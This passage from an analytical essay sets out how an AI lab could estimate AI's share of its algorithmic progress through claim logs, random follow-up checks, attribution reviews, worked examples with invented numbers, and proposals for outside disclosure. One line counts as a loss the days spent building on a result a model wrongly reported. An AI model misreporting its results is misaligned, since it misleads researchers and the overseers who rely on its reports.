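Each entry records the size of the claimed improvement, the evidence for it, the model version and the number of earlier attempts. For a training method, the size would be the reduction in computing power needed to reach a given score. The evidence might be six pairs of training runs or one engineer's guess. Recording entries promptly matters because people lose track of what they and their agents did. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee on the days when everything breaks: "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

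At the end of the quarter, someone outside the research teams draws a random sample of the claims, because the teams would probably choose the claims they were surest of. Engineers then remeasure each sampled contribution at the scale where the laboratory uses it, against a well-tuned baseline.

Other reviewers judge the attribution share. They read the project's messages, code changes and AI transcripts, but not the original claim, because someone who has read "the model discovered this by itself" will tend to look for evidence of it. They estimate how much of the contribution the laboratory would have lacked at the end of the quarter without AI. If they need to ask anything, they send every team the same written questions. In its review of Anthropic's February survey, METR warned that staff might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey to give answers that imply low risk.

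The laboratory also draws a random sample of projects that nobody made claims about, and reviewers estimate AI's contribution to those too. This sample captures routine help, including gains that researchers can fail to report once they stop thinking of the automated task as part of their job, as Chan and colleagues point out. The reviewers should also subtract losses, such as the days a team spent building on a result that the model had wrongly reported.

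If a claim takes five working days to check and an ordinary project takes one, checking eight claims and forty projects takes 80 days. A laboratory with 500 researchers has about 32,500 working days in a quarter, so the checks would use about 0.25% of them. The repeated runs would also need computing power.

### Twenty claims and eight checks

Double sampling combines a cheap measurement of everything with an accurate measurement of a small random part. Here the cheap measurement is the size that people claimed, and the accurate one is the result of the follow-up. The small sample shows how the two are related, and the laboratory applies that relation to the whole list:

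AI's total = total claimed × (AI's part of the checked claims / claimed size of the same claims)

The numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory logs twenty claims in a quarter, and their claimed sizes add up to 60% of the quarter's algorithmic progress. If AI did produce 60% of the progress, the laboratory would have made only 40% of it without AI, so AI made its algorithms improve 1/(1 − 0.60) = 2.5 times as fast.

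The laboratory checks eight of the claims. The sizes are in percentage points of the quarter's progress.

| Claim | Claimed size | Size after checking | Part due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| B | 5.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| C | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| D | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| E | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| F | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| G | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| H | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **24.0** | **10.8** | **6.5** |

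About 45% of the claimed size survives, and 60% of that is due to AI, so AI accounts for 27% of what people claimed. Applying that share to all twenty claims, we estimate that AI accounts for about 16% of the quarter's progress, a speed-up of 1.19x.

The laboratory also has 200 projects that produced no claim. Reviewers examine 40 of them and find that AI contributed an average of 0.075 points to each, after subtracting losses. Across all 200, that adds up to 15% of the quarter's progress.

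| | AI's share of progress | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claims as reported | 60% | 2.5x |
| With corrected sizes | 27% | 1.37x |
| With corrected attribution | 16% | 1.19x |
| With unreported help added | 31% | 1.45x |

The original list overstated AI's contribution by a factor of almost two. But an analyst who corrected only the inflated claims would have estimated a 19% gain in speed instead of 45%, because nearly half of AI's help was in projects that nobody had reported.

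These figures cover algorithmic progress only. Under Greenblatt's formula, the corrected 1.45x makes overall progress 1.3 times as fast. The uncorrected 2.5x would have made it twice as fast, which is the warning level in Anthropic's safety policy.

The formula uses the claimed sizes, even though they are exaggerated, because larger claims still tend to correspond to larger contributions. Suppose the random draw had included bigger claims, adding up to 30 points, of which 8.1 were due to AI. Multiplying 8.1 by 20/8 would give 20%, which is too high because the sampled claims are larger than usual. The ratio of 8.1 to 30 is still 27%, so the formula still gives 16%.

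### The range around the estimate

Eight checks leave a good deal of uncertainty. If the laboratory has N claims and checks n of them, the standard error of AI's total is roughly

N × √[(1/n − 1/N) × d²]

where d is the standard deviation of the gap between each claim's AI part and 27% of its claimed size. In the example d is 0.43 points, so the standard error is 2.4 points. With only eight checks, a 95% range extends about 2.4 standard errors each way, so AI's share from the claims is between 11% and 22%. Adding the 15% of unreported help gives a speed-up between 1.34x and 1.58x. Without the claimed sizes, the laboratory would have needed to check eleven claims to be this precise.

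The 15% is uncertain as well. If AI's contribution to the ordinary projects has a standard deviation of 0.15 points, the standard error of their total is 4.2 points, and the full range for the speed-up is 1.27x to 1.70x.

| Claims checked | Ordinary projects checked | 95% range for the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 | 1.27x to 1.70x |
| 20 | 40 | 1.29x to 1.66x |
| 8 | 80 | 1.32x to 1.62x |

Checking the twelve remaining claims on the list would barely improve the estimate. The laboratory would learn more by examining forty more projects that nobody had talked about, and at a day per project, this would also take less time.

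These ranges cover only the uncertainty from random sampling. If all the reviewers give AI too much credit, every figure in the table is too high. Small samples can also miss rare failures. If exactly two of the twenty claims were worthless, a random sample of eight would include neither of them 35% of the time.

The range would be much wider at a laboratory where AI did most of the work, because the formula divides by the part of progress that doesn't depend on AI. An error of ten percentage points either way gives a speed-up between 1.3x and 1.7x if AI's estimated share is 31%, but between 3.3x and 10x if it is 80%.

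### One very large claim

The example assumed that no single claim dominates. Suppose instead that one claim accounts for 30 of the 60 points, and that 21.6 of those 30 are due to AI, while the other nineteen claims still shrink to 27% of their claimed size. After adding the unreported help, the true speed-up is 1.81x.

A random sample of eight claims includes the large claim only 40% of the time. If it does, the laboratory applies that claim's good result to the rest of the list and estimates about 2.0x. If it doesn't, the laboratory applies the poor results of ordinary claims to the large one and estimates 1.45x. Both estimates are wrong, and in the second case the usual error formula wouldn't reveal the problem, because the sample would look ordinary.

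The solution is to always check the largest claims and sample only from the rest. The laboratory then counts the large claim at its measured 21.6 points, estimates 8.1 for the other nineteen, adds the 15, and gets an uplift of 1.81x. If the large claim had been worthless, the same method would have given 1.30x. When a few contributions may produce most of the progress, as the fat tails at Bing suggest, most of the checking effort should go to the largest claims.

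### Results that people would have found a month later

The reviewers ask what the laboratory would have lacked at the end of the quarter, so timing matters. Suppose people would have found each of AI's claimed results one month later, without taking time from other work. The laboratory would then still have had everything AI found in the first two months by the end of the quarter. If AI's results came evenly through the quarter, only a third of them count. AI's share estimated from the claims falls from 16% to about 5%, and the speed-up including unreported help falls from 1.45x to 1.26x.

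If the laboratory measures a whole year instead, a one-month delay removes only a twelfth of the year's results, and the speed-up is 1.20x. The longer period gives a better idea of how fast research is going. A laboratory that always gets its results a month early has a constant lead, and AI speeds research up for good only if that lead keeps growing.

The estimate changes if two researchers would have needed the whole month to find the answer. AI then also freed two researcher-months of work, and the estimate should include whatever the researchers did with that time. Each log entry should therefore record both how much later people would have had the answer without AI and how much work it would have taken them.

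### Contributions that multiply

The effects of improvements to algorithms usually multiply, although adding up shares is simpler. Cotra describes a model's capabilities as depending on "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency gains researchers have found.

Suppose a laboratory's algorithms become 1.6 times as efficient in a quarter. A method developed by people improves efficiency by a factor of 1.28, and one developed by AI improves it by a factor of 1.25. Without the AI's method, the total factor would have been 1.28 instead of 1.6, so AI seems to account for 0.32 of the 0.60 gain, or 53%. By the same reasoning, the people's method accounts for 58%, so the two shares add up to more than 100%.

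Logarithms solve this, because the logarithms of two factors add up to the logarithm of their product:

AI's share = log 1.25 / log 1.6 = 47%

The other method's share is 53%, and the total is 100%.

The difference can matter in the main example. Suppose the algorithms there also became 1.6 times as efficient, through many small contributions. If reviewers measured each contribution by how much of the quarter's gain would disappear without it, AI's true share is 25% instead of 31%, and the speed-up is 1.33x. If they tested each contribution alone on the old system, AI's true share is 40% and the speed-up is 1.66x. A laboratory avoids both errors by recording every training improvement as a factor and adding the logarithms of those factors.

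Even adding the logarithms of the gains overstates their combined effect when two methods remove the same waste, because the second has little left to improve. A training run with all of AI's methods removed at once would measure the combined effect.

### Working from published stories

A forecaster outside the company has no log or random sample, and usually has no size for half of the claims, but can still do a rougher version of the same calculation.

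The estimate starts by matching each claim to a reference class, a group of similar claims that somebody has already checked. For a training method measured once on a small model, the closest match is the optimizer retests, which left 10% to 25% of the claimed gain. A computer-checked proof needs only a correction for attribution. The available reference classes are themselves selected. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 experiments on how AI helps people with the 16 researchers who ran them. Three of the experiments were unlikely ever to be made public because of commercial or security concerns, and only one of the researchers worked at an AI company.

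Next the forecaster states a range for the denominator that nobody published: how many other projects used AI, and how much it helped them on average. Some of those projects failed and cost time, so the average could be close to zero. Suppose a company publishes five stories that together claim 25% of a quarter's algorithmic progress. (These numbers are invented too.)

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
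| Part of the claimed size that survives | 20% | 45% | 80% |
| Part of that due to AI | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| **AI's share from the stories** | 2% | 7% | 16% |
| Other projects that used AI | 50 | 150 | 300 |
| Average help to each (points) | 0 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| **AI's share from other projects** | 0% | 10.5% | 30% |
| **Speed-up** | 1.02x | 1.21x | 1.85x |

The outer columns are extreme because every assumption in them errs in the same direction. Even there, the five published stories add at most 16 points, while the guess about unpublished work adds as much as 30. The estimate therefore depends less on how far a forecaster discounts the stories than on that guess.

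The last step is to check the estimate against total progress. Suppose the company's benchmark scores are rising 1.3 times as fast as they used to, and its computing power for training is growing no faster than before. Under Greenblatt's formula, its algorithms are improving about 1.45 times as fast. If AI caused between half and all of that increase, the speed-up from AI is between about 1.2x and 1.45x, which makes both ends of the table look unlikely.

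Estimating AI's share of the increase is difficult even for people with inside access. METR put it at about 80% for Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below 50%. Under Greenblatt's exponents, doubling both staff speed and computing power for experiments makes algorithms improve twice as fast, while doubling staff speed alone makes them improve only 1.46 times as fast. Whether the rest should be attributed to AI depends on whether the company would have bought the extra computing power anyway.

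Public scores can also be late. IFP, a think tank, noted in a 2026 report that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August, although Anthropic's own scores showed one. An outsider relying on the public scores that month would have had reason to choose the low end of the range, even though it was becoming hard to defend.

By November the check gave the opposite result for Anthropic. METR's estimates imply a 1.8x speedup in AI progress. Under Greenblatt's formula, that requires algorithms to improve 2.2 times as fast, which would make AI responsible for about 55% of algorithmic progress. A forecaster whose corrected stories added up to 7% of that progress would have to conclude that the stories left out most of AI's help or that METR's estimate was far too high.

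### What companies could record and disclose

Several proposals from 2026 would give outsiders better inputs for this calculation. Most concern total progress or staff opinions.

IFP wants each company to publish how quickly its models are improving and its rate of discoveries, with the improvement broken down by source, such as better data or better algorithms. METR suggested that Anthropic report how its algorithmic efficiency changes over time, or what it spends on different parts of research. Either proposal would supply the quarter's total, which the worked example took as known, but wouldn't divide it between AI and people. Chan and colleagues include gains in computing efficiency among the 14 measures they propose, and acknowledge that this measure can't show what caused a gain.

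Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the exact question from its staff survey and how long people spent answering it. It also wanted named leaders to personally estimate a precisely defined quantity and, ideally, an outside organization to run such surveys the same way at every company. These changes would make self-reports easier to interpret, but someone would still have to check them against the work.

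Two proposals come closer to the random follow-up. Chan and colleagues suggest examining randomly selected code changes, data analyses and training-run logs, and recording how many have defects and how long people took to find them. They rate this as one of the harder measures to collect, partly because people may disagree about what counts as a defect and most outputs mix human and AI work. A laboratory could use the same sample to estimate AI's contribution to ordinary projects.

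Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors choose contributions and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If they can't, development of that contribution stops until they can. The auditors would learn a lot about who did what, but using their interviews for attribution would be risky, because people who could lose a project for understanding it too little have a reason to exaggerate their own part in it.

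None of these proposals includes a log of claims made before anyone checks them, or reviewers who judge attribution without seeing the claim. Cotra (2026) complains more generally in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk and safety that others could verify. A log entry with a size, a date and a stated kind of evidence would be a claim of this kind about AI's contributions to research.

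The proposals differ most on who should see the information. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, calls for the federal government to be able to see the growing automation of AI research. IFP favors public disclosure but would keep it voluntary, except on matters such as risk management and incidents. It points out that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires disclosures specific to automated research. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can materially speed up AI research. The report would reveal that a model had this capability, but not how much it had contributed.

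The most extreme option is the "total research transparency" that the AI Futures Project proposes as part of an agreement between the United States and China. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes it as letting everyone see almost anything an AI researcher can see and run almost any experiment a researcher can run. Outsiders could then draw their own random samples without needing the company's log.

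A laboratory could disclose far less and still give readers useful information. In the worked example, it could publish that it logged twenty claims, checked eight at random, kept 27% of their claimed size, and found another 15% of progress in unreported work. A competitor would learn nothing about any method from those figures, and an outside reviewer who had seen the full log could confirm them.

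The reviewer would need to be free to publish any result. If the company could block unfavorable reviews, readers would see only the favorable ones, which would create a new selection problem. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review. It didn't use that power, but METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.
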